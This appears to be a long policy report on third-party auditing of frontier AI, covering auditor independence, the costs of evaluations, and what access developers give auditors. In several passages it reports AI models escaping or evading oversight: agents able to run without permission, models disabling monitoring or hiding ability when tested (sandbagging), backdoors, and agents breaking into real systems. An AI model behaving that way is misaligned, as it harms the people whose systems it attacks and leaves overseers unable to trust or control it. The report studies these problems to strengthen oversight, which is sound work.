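On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, called for many more departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He invited people who leave to join LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, or similar groups. LawZero tries to build safer AI and does not audit developers, so if Bengio persuades people to leave, auditors will have to compete with LawZero to recruit them.

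Benton and Jacob Coxon had both left before the letter appeared. Coxon, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned in September and, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), decided to leave the industry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key employees publicly endorsed Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. Benton described colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

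Whether a safety researcher does more good outside an AI company depends on that fear and on how much access the auditor has. One more person adds about 3 percent to METR's staff of 35, but only about 0.02 percent to Anthropic's staff of roughly 5,300. But an auditor with little access can't make much use of a recruit's knowledge.

Evaluators also move, or consider moving, to AI developers. Citing METR's disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR had answered "No" to a question about staff who simultaneously worked for the developer. The question comes from AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. METR's answer was correct because the question covers neither job talks nor recent employment. For the same reason, the question did not apply to Tom Cunningham,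 who had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

Beliefs that auditors share with developers' staff are harder to disclose than employers they have in common. Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026). The two groups have many of the same friends and professional contacts, and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. The researchers worry that this could produce a "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny. For example, an auditor and a developer might both concentrate on AI agents escaping control and neglect how a chatbot treats someone in a mental health crisis.

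METR's work shows that auditors from this circle can still be tough. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents at the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running without permission on a small scale. But METR's staff already worry about this risk, so the report is weak evidence that they would notice a problem outside their main interests. Former employees may also lean towards alarming findings. Someone who has publicly accused a company of endangering humanity may struggle to convince the company or a court that they had no preferred result. Kalkar and colleagues say auditors may hold views about AI as long as those views do not decide the findings in advance.

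The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends that each developer use several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This would help only if the organisations really differed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that some people had ties to more than one Forum member, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A developer should therefore choose at least one auditor from outside this network.

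### Training, proficiency tests and certificates

Officials and researchers have called for more trained auditors for years. In *ecosystem requirements*, the US government agency NTIA called a supply of qualified auditors and testers part of the "linchpin" of robust evaluation and supported training and accreditation. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) examined in *Going pro?* how AI assurance could become a profession, with codes of conduct like those in medicine, law and banking.

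Kalkar and colleagues' more detailed plan would test evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, by giving them cases to which the examiner already knows the answer. Where possible, the examiner would slip these cases into ordinary work so that nobody could make a special effort. For AI, an examiner might train a model to cheat on certain coding tasks and see whether an audit team caught it. That would measure the team's skill much better than a written exam, but five specialists who spent a week on a planted case would cost about $50,000 in staff time.

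Evaluators who passed could earn a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential. Kalkar and colleagues model it on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' AI governance certificate, and suggest versions for particular sectors or regions. A separate body would accredit the certifier, and an auditor would need certified staff to hold IVO status. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new institution to accredit evaluators. No accredited certificate for AI evaluators exists yet, nor do the criteria or institutions needed to award one.

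Certificates would help a developer or regulator that could not otherwise tell a good auditor from a bad one. They could also open the field to people without contacts at METR, such as a statistician from a drug company. But the people best able to write the exam today already work in the field, and they could require candidates to agree with their view of AI risk. The exam would also be hard to keep current. One of the association's privacy certificates requires renewal every two years, while Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading developers release a new model about every two months. At that rate, a single company could release a dozen models between renewals.

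Certification will probably come too late for the first compulsory audits. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, points out that financial auditing and product safety took decades to build their systems of standards and licences, usually after failures and crises. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, a little over a year away. A student who starts a PhD now will still be studying when they begin, but an experienced security investigator or statistician could learn the basics of AI evaluation in months. Paying for that retraining would add more auditors by 2028 than designing a certificate.

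## How much computing an audit needs, and when it can replace deeper access

For a standard test of a model, computing usually costs much less than staff. Computing becomes far more expensive when an auditor wants to show that a dangerous behaviour is very rare. Auditors can't answer some questions at any budget unless the developer lets them see more than the model's outputs.

### The cost of one evaluation

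An auditor can estimate the cost of putting a model through a test by multiplying four numbers:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose a test has 150 tasks and the model gets six attempts at each, for a total of 900 attempts. If each attempt uses 2 million tokens, the test uses 1.8 billion. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, it costs $18,000, or $20 per attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a real test of similar size, with more than a hundred tasks, six attempts at each and about 1,000 attempts in all.

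An AI agent can process two million tokens on one task, but most of them are repeats. The agent works in steps, and at each step the software usually sends the model the whole record of its work so far. If an agent takes 40 steps and adds 2,500 tokens at each one, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2 million. A task with twice as many steps would take about four times as many tokens.

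Developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, which they keep in a cache. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 for input, $25 for output and $0.50 for text read from the cache. At these prices, a model that wrote a quarter of the tokens would cost an average of $10 per million without the cache, as in the example. With the cache, the 40-step agent would cost only about $3 per attempt, even if it wrote half of the new text, and the whole test would cost less than $3,000. The choice of model affects the cost as much. *TraceBench* (2026) lists output from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7 at $1.20 per million tokens and output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $30.

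The main run is only part of the bill. The table adds the other parts, with our assumptions for each.

| Part of the evaluation | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 900 attempts at $20 | $18,000 |
| Elicitation | 40 combinations of prompts and tools, each tried once on 30 practice tasks | $24,000 |
| Test environments | A separate rented computer for each of the 2,100 attempts, four hours each at $0.50 an hour | $4,200 |
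| Grading by another AI model | 2,100 records of 100,000 tokens at $10 per million | $2,100 |
| Hardware for white-box work | 25 chips for a week at $3 an hour each | $12,600 |
| Human comparison runs | Two people per task, four hours each at $150 an hour | $180,000 |

The hardware estimate depends on the model's size. Each weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory, or two of the 80-gigabyte graphics processing units (GPUs) that researchers often use. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 25 of these GPUs. An auditor can run white-box tests on rented GPUs only if the model's weights are public or the developer hands them over. Otherwise the developer has to run the tests on its own machines.

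Human comparison runs show how hard the tasks are. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The hourly rate in the table is the one METR assumed in a different study, according to The Decoder. An auditor can reuse the human results for every later model, so spread over ten models they would cost $18,000 per model, the same as the main run. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models that can do work that takes humans more than 16 hours. Longer tasks cost more to time, and adding a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 for each person who tried it.

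Excluding the human runs, the computing in the table comes to $60,900, about 15 percent of the $400,000 that five specialists cost for eight weeks. Extra computing would not speed the work up much. METR says its 1,000 or so attempts should in theory take about a day, but they typically take at least one to two weeks because staff have to repair broken tasks, restart failed runs and check whether the model cheated.

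### What published evaluations have cost

Researchers have published the cost of several recent evaluations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran nine models through nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *PiSAs* (2026) tested whether AI agents that serve several people handle information appropriately. *FutureSim* (2026) required agents to adapt as software replayed real-world events, and *ResearchGym* (2026) had them attempt real AI research. According to The Decoder, METR asked six models to speed up an AI training run that people had already optimised heavily.

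| What the agents did | Published cost | Cost per attempt or run |
|---|---|---|
| Handled several users' information | About $1,550 in all | $0.08 to $0.41 |
| Coding, web browsing, science, customer service | About $40,000 for 21,730 attempts | About $1.84 |
| Followed replayed world events | $50 to $150 for two cheaper models, under $50 for grading, plus one GPU | Up to about $200 |
| AI research tasks | Over $300 in API credits, about $360 for a GPU | About $660 for the full set |
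| Sped up AI training | Limit of $10,000 per run | Up to $10,000 |

The $20 attempt in the example is well within this range. Kapoor and Stroebl's agents used 2.5 billion tokens at an average of about $16 per million, a somewhat higher price than the example assumes. Their attempts were cheap because they averaged only about 115,000 tokens each.

Longer tasks have kept evaluations expensive even though tokens have become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) was rising overall. Running SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, had reached thousands of dollars for some models. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through it at several hundred dollars and notes that developing an agent can take dozens of passes.

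EarlyEval cuts the cost by predicting whether an attempt will succeed and stopping it once the prediction is confident enough. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines another method, running only some of the tasks. Both are better for ranking models than for safety testing. EarlyEval might stop an attempt before the agent does something dangerous, and tasks that separated strong agents from weak ones last year might not reveal a new kind of failure. Auditors can also save money by paying for a subscription instead of using the API. The FutureSim team ran the most expensive models on plans that cost about $220 a month, and thought the same work might cost around ten times as much through the API. An auditor testing an unreleased model usually can't do this, because nobody sells subscriptions to it.

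Safety auditors also have a reason to spend more than a typical benchmark team, because a criminal or a hostile government may be willing to spend far more than such a team on an attempt to do harm with a model. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what its tests cost and learned that the figures would be hard to compare. METR's headline results are meant to show the best a model can do regardless of cost, which is a sensible aim when testing whether a model could do serious harm.

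### Why confidence is expensive

Suppose the model succeeds in half of its 900 attempts. Its true success rate may be a little higher or lower, because the result depends partly on chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance error. For independent attempts it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. Here it is 1.7 percentage points, so the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is between 47 and 53 percent.

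Because n is under a square root, the auditor needs four times as many attempts to halve the error. That means 3,600 attempts and $72,000. Halving it again takes 14,400 attempts and $288,000.

Real evaluations are less precise than this because six attempts at the same task are not independent. METR examined the results of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose all 150 tasks in the example followed this pattern, with a 50 percent success rate on the mixed ones. Differences between tasks would then contribute a variance of 0.167, and chance differences between attempts at the same task would contribute 0.083. The standard error would be √(0.167/150 + 0.083/900), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 900 attempts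 would give about as much information as 208 independent ones.

Giving the model 24 attempts at each task instead of six would quadruple the bill but reduce the error only from 3.5 points to 3.4. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the error, but someone would have to write the 450 new tasks, and human comparison runs for them would cost another $540,000 at the rates in the table. A large donation of tokens would therefore do little to help an auditor who is short of good tasks. Extra attempts are more useful if the auditor only wants to know how the model does on these 150 tasks, for example to compare it with an earlier version.

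Rare behaviour is the most expensive thing to measure. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model tries to disable its monitoring software, and sees no case in n independent test runs. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no case would be (1−r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than that. After 900 runs without a case, the model might still do it once in every 300 runs. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the auditor needs 30,000 runs without a case, which cost $600,000 at $20 each, more than the five specialists cost. If a single case occurred, the auditor would need about 47,000 runs in total, at a cost of about $950,000.

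A model that misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks could still misbehave 100 times a day if it were popular enough to receive a million tasks a day.

Short tests cost much less. At $0.24 per attempt, the average in the PiSAs test, 30,000 attempts would cost $7,200. An auditor can therefore establish a tight upper bound on how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, but would struggle to do the same for an agent that works for hours.

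These limits hold only for situations like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If it can recognise a test and hold back, 30,000 clean attempts are little evidence of what it does in ordinary use. Auditors can search for inputs that cause the behaviour instead of sampling at random. A search can find a problem in far fewer attempts, but it does not show how often the problem would occur in practice.

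### Computing for the auditors' own research

Auditors also need computing between evaluations, to write software, build tests and try new methods. For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the AI use of the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, or 1.5 times a $400,000 salary. The $18,000 main run costs as much as seven and a half days of that researcher's use.

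If METR's hypothetical team of 40 technical staff used as much and paid list prices, tokens would cost $24 million a year, more than the $20.8 million cost of the staff. The $71 million that METR raised in 2026 would then cover staff and tokens for 1.6 years, instead of staff alone for 3.4 years.

Heavy users need far more. OpenAI's top researchers use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Use has also been rising very fast, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values it at API prices. Three more doublings would take the median to $19,200 a day. Growth that fast can't last long, but an auditor that set its research budget in the spring of 2026 probably set it too low.

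OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. It pays for chips and electricity, which presumably cost less, so the gap between what its researchers and outside auditors can afford to use is wider than the difference in dollars. METR makes up part of the gap with free tokens from developers. Auditors may also need less than OpenAI's researchers do, since they aren't building the next model. If each person used a quarter of the OpenAI median, a staff of 40 would use $6 million a year. But an auditor whose staff work without AI tools will fall behind the company it is checking, particularly if those tools help the company produce new models and safety arguments faster.

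Some research projects are expensive in themselves. In METR's study of AI training, one run by each of the six models could have cost $60,000.

### Trading access for data and computing

Auditors and developers argue mostly about access. Developers worry about trade secrets and private data, and even ordinary API access can help outsiders copy a model or extract text it was trained on. If an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing, the two sides would have more room to negotiate.

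In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when computing can replace deeper access. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to detect something an auditor might look for, using only the information the auditor would have. They varied three resources: how much of the model's inner workings the probe could use, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was. For each combination, they retrained the probe and scored it on cases not used in training.

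Combinations of access and data that give equal scores form a level curve. If one curve includes both a probe with little access and a lot of data and a probe with more access and less data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other. The "exchange rate" is how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. If more data never raises the probe's score, data can't replace access.

They applied this to three audit tasks. The first two involve classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the output.

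| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | How different are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Least access | Prediction only | Prediction only | Text of the reply |
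| Next level | Raw score behind the prediction | Raw score behind the prediction | Probability of each word in the reply |
| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

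The number after each language model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights. The team ran each combination of resources 64 times, with different random starting points and different splits of the data.

For fairness, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access to the model's hidden layers. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was at least moderately large. Hidden-layer access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

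In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a similar input from the opposite category. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, probes scored about 0.5 however much data or computing they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little. With full access the average was about 0.7, partly because it includes probes with almost no data.

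For the lie detection task, the team used transcripts in which a language model had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17 without access to hidden layers, but by only about 0.06 with it.

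Gemma is the clearest example of the trade-off between transcripts and deeper access. A probe that read one hidden layer scored 0.930 with 100 transcripts. A probe that read no hidden layers, only the words and their probabilities, needed 3,000 transcripts to reach 0.932. Access to one hidden layer therefore replaced about 2,900 transcripts. The trade-off was very different for the other models, as the table shows for the largest probes.

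| Model | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | No hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts | Transcripts needed to make up for the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.883 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000 |

An auditor could not know in advance how much computing it would take to replace deeper access to a new model. To measure that, researchers need full access to the model and a set of cases with known answers, and an auditor who had both would have little need to replace access with computing.

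Labeling extra transcripts can also cost much more than generating them. Producing 2,900 short replies might cost a few dollars, but the probe also needs labels showing which replies are lies. The team had those labels from an existing dataset. If a specialist needed five minutes to label each transcript, the work would take about six weeks and cost $60,000 at METR's rates. For Gemma, that is roughly what an auditor would pay to make up for not having access to one hidden layer.

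All of the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models facing a user with harmful intentions deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and probes for Llama and Mistral scored about as well as guessing. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies, probably because they learned details of the training examples that had nothing to do with lying in general. An auditor who bought thousands of similar transcripts could end up more confident but less able to catch a new kind of deception.

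### What probe size leaves out

Goyal and colleagues measured computing by the size of the probe and found that it helped little with lie detection. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times as large scored at most 0.035 higher. The largest lie detection probes at each level of access had about 30,000 parameters, while the models they checked had tens of billions. Probe size has little to do with an auditor's main costs, which are running the model under test, improving its prompts and tools, and searching for inputs that make it fail. The number of queries in this study is closer to those costs.

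A larger probe could also do little to improve lie detection. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case. With access to hidden layers, the probes already fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so better examples would help more than a larger probe.

The fairness result has the opposite problem. Some of the benefit attributed to compute may come from making the probe large enough to read its input, because the probes took in more numbers as the number of queries rose, and the smallest were only one or two artificial neurons wide. An auditor could also estimate a fairness gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's, which takes almost no computing.

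The resources were not fully separate either. The size limit applied to each level of access, so a probe with access to more layers had more parameters in total. The lie detection data came from fewer than 500 statements per model, so many of the 3,000 transcripts repeated the same statements in different settings, and new statements might have helped more.

Passing the main set of transcripts through all four language models took 2.4 GPU-hours, and training the whole range of lie detection probes took 458. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total is under $1,400. A small auditor can easily afford white-box work on a model of this size, once it has the model.

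The team acknowledges that three tasks cannot represent all audits, and that the largest model it tested had 72 billion parameters. The result most likely to hold elsewhere is that the value of access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. The exact amounts of computing that can replace deeper access will probably be different for a frontier model.

### What black-box tests miss

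The strongest evidence for deeper access comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which four teams investigated a language model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the one with only API access did not. This is closer to a real audit than the probe experiments, because the teams had to work out what to look for. But four teams is a small number, and all three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which of the two was decisive. A developer that shared its weights but kept its data private might give auditors much less help than the result suggests.

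*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why extra queries may not solve such problems. A model can receive so many different inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter. For example, the model may have a backdoor, meaning that someone trained it to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase is three words long and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a tenth of a cent each would cost $125 billion.

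With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and follow the changes that bring the model closer to a failure. This is much more efficient than guessing, though it doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find a backdoor. Testing a model by training it further also requires more than black-box access. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to explain it, and a little extra training can reveal this. This test matters most if criminals might steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them.

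Black-box tests also cover the product only as a whole, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply. The developer might later remove the filter, or use the same model inside the company without it. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Repeating the same questions would only make the misleading result look more precise.

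Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which they argue would help auditors choose better tests and trace faults to their causes. Three members of the team worked at Apollo Research, which sells evaluations and would benefit from wider access, though their technical argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is stronger support for the claim that access makes more tests possible than for the claim that those tests usually change an audit's conclusion. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box methods for detecting deception did only slightly better than black-box ones.

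Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. It also shows how the system behaves, which an auditor who studies the weights still has to work out. They don't claim it is always enough, and they ask when stronger access is necessary. Cen later worked on the exchange-rate study, which begins to answer that question.

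For some audits, more computing can be more useful than deeper access. To find out whether a model can break into a practice network, an auditor needs good tasks, careful elicitation and many attempts. Measuring how often a chatbot gives harmful advice to ordinary users requires the same things. Once the auditor has the right version of the model, with and without its filters, another $50,000 of tokens may help more than access to its weights.

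Computing is a much worse substitute for deeper access when the auditor suspects that the model or the developer is hiding something. OpenAI donated credits for METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But according to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved. More credits would not have let them test how that model would behave if the same situation arose again.

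Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing together for each type of audit. A fairness audit might allow many queries but no access to hidden layers. A deception audit might include access to at least one hidden layer and labelled examples of several kinds of lie. If a law guaranteed auditors white-box access but no computing, they could be unable to use that access, and if it guaranteed only free tokens, they could run thousands of tests that miss the problem.

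## What developers can supply

Developers can give auditors computing, deeper access to a model, information about how they built it, staff time and permission to test it. Each uses the developer's resources or exposes it to some risk. A developer can also supply any of them in a form too limited to be of much help, such as plenty of free tokens but only three days to use them.

### Tokens and a fixed version of the model

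Free tokens let an auditor run more attempts, but the developer gives up computing it could have sold or used for its own research. The auditor also needs a high rate limit, the cap on how much an account can use a model in a given time. The 900-attempt test costed earlier used 1.8 billion tokens. It would take at least 15 hours at 2 million tokens a minute and 12.5 days at 100,000. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that the limits on ordinary commercial access may prevent evaluators from getting statistically meaningful results.

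Early access lets an auditor find a danger before the public can use the model, but the developer risks a leak about an unreleased product. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, or saved versions from training, since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). However, a developer can keep changing the model after the auditor has started. Nobody can repeat the test unless the developer keeps the same version available after its successor comes out, and running an old model for a few auditors ties up chips that could serve customers.

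### Versions without refusals or filters

Developers usually protect a released model in two ways. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters, which are smaller AI systems that screen prompts and replies. An auditor who can switch off the filters and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, can measure how much the model could help a criminal who got past the protections.

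OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse, helpful-only versions of its models, and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor its models, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. Few private auditors have described access this deep.

A developer that shares an unprotected model risks it helping anyone who gets hold of it, or doing damage by itself. OpenAI (2026) described an accident at Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents, and the company paused all outside cybersecurity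 tests of its unreleased models while it drew up new conditions for testers.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its filters caught a prompt about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. But for requests about building frontier AI, Anthropic weakened Fable's own answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

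That is a small share of ordinary use, but it affects tests of whether a model can speed up AI development, which safety auditors particularly want to run. Because a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as a lack of skill, an auditor using the public version could have concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was.

AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion is appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. In it, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer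 to build, whereas a hidden filter could be narrower and ready sooner. From that week, Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

Even visible filters made Fable 5 hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how four evaluators handled them. When a prompt sent through the API was flagged, the API returned a refusal, and the evaluator could count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

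| Evaluator | Effect of the filters | What the evaluator did |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 took over on about 8 percent of tasks | Published one blended score |
| Vals AI | Nearly every biology and cybersecurity question refused | Published scores with and without Opus 4.8's answers |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35 percent of tasks refused | Separated the tasks Fable 5 had done alone |
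| ARC Prize Foundation | Not measured | Declined to run its private test |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent and came second when Vals AI included the answers from Opus 4.8, but scored 56 percent and came 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Its overall score on the Vals Index hardly changed, because few of the other questions set off the filters. ARC Prize objected to Anthropic's requirement that all users let it keep their prompts for 30 days, because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. OpenAI has offered some testers "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no copy.

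The Batch concluded that the filters had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. That is true of the public version on the topics the filters blocked, but an evaluator could avoid the problem by testing with the filters off. AISI had access to Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, without its cybersecurity filters. A complete evaluation needs the unfiltered version to measure what the model can do, and the public version to measure what the public can get from it.

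The version with filters then changed. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's protections. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also caught harmless coding requests more often. June scores that counted refusals as failures were therefore out of date. Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting bypasses and promised government testers earlier access, help from its technical staff and a "significant" amount of computing. It made no such promise to private auditors in that announcement.

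### Reasoning, further training and internal workings

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal whether it was unable to do a task or deliberately did badly, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI gave several outside testers direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought so that they could look for sandbagging. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. An auditor who gets only a summary may miss evidence that the full reasoning contains.

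For fine-tuning (further training), the auditor supplies its own examples. The examples that best bring out hidden abilities would also be useful to a criminal, so a leak from the auditor could be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning. If the developer screened out harmful examples first, the auditor could not run the most important tests.

Some of this work is too large for most outsiders to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained the model further to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major developers could repeat the experiment, so it asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons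 for rejecting others. Such a review needs far less computing than a full evaluation, but the reviewers have to trust that the developer gave them complete results.

A developer can provide white-box access while keeping the weights on its own machines, by letting the auditor request activations or other internal values through a special API. A modest version provides log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These let an auditor estimate a success rate from fewer attempts, but Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that outsiders can also use them to work out secret details of a model's size and design. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Partial access may still be very useful, since access to a single hidden layer gave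 most of the benefit in the lie detection experiments described earlier.

### Documents, staff and time

The least a developer can disclose about its own tests is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Giving this assurance took OpenAI almost no effort, and METR had no way to check it. Sample sizes and methods would let an auditor judge the quality of the developer's tests, and full reports and transcripts would let the auditor look for mistakes. But a full transcript may contain trade secrets or instructions for making a pathogen, so Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that don't affect the result.

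Auditors also need engineers who can explain the documents and fix access problems. These engineers are expensive and busy, especially just before a release, and a developer can slow an audit by answering questions late. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate the work, which would help only if the coordinator could get prompt answers from the engineers.

Time is often the scarcest resource developers provide. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor working at the pace of METR's standard test might not finish one full run in a week, let alone repeat it with better prompts. A longer evaluation may delay a release, which can cost a developer far more than the auditor's salaries and tokens.

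### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues group these provisions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. At AL3 the auditor also gets gradients, which show how small changes to the model's weights or input would affect its output.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Early and helpful-only versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, any training objective, full access to the filters |
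| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents and how the developer chose them |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
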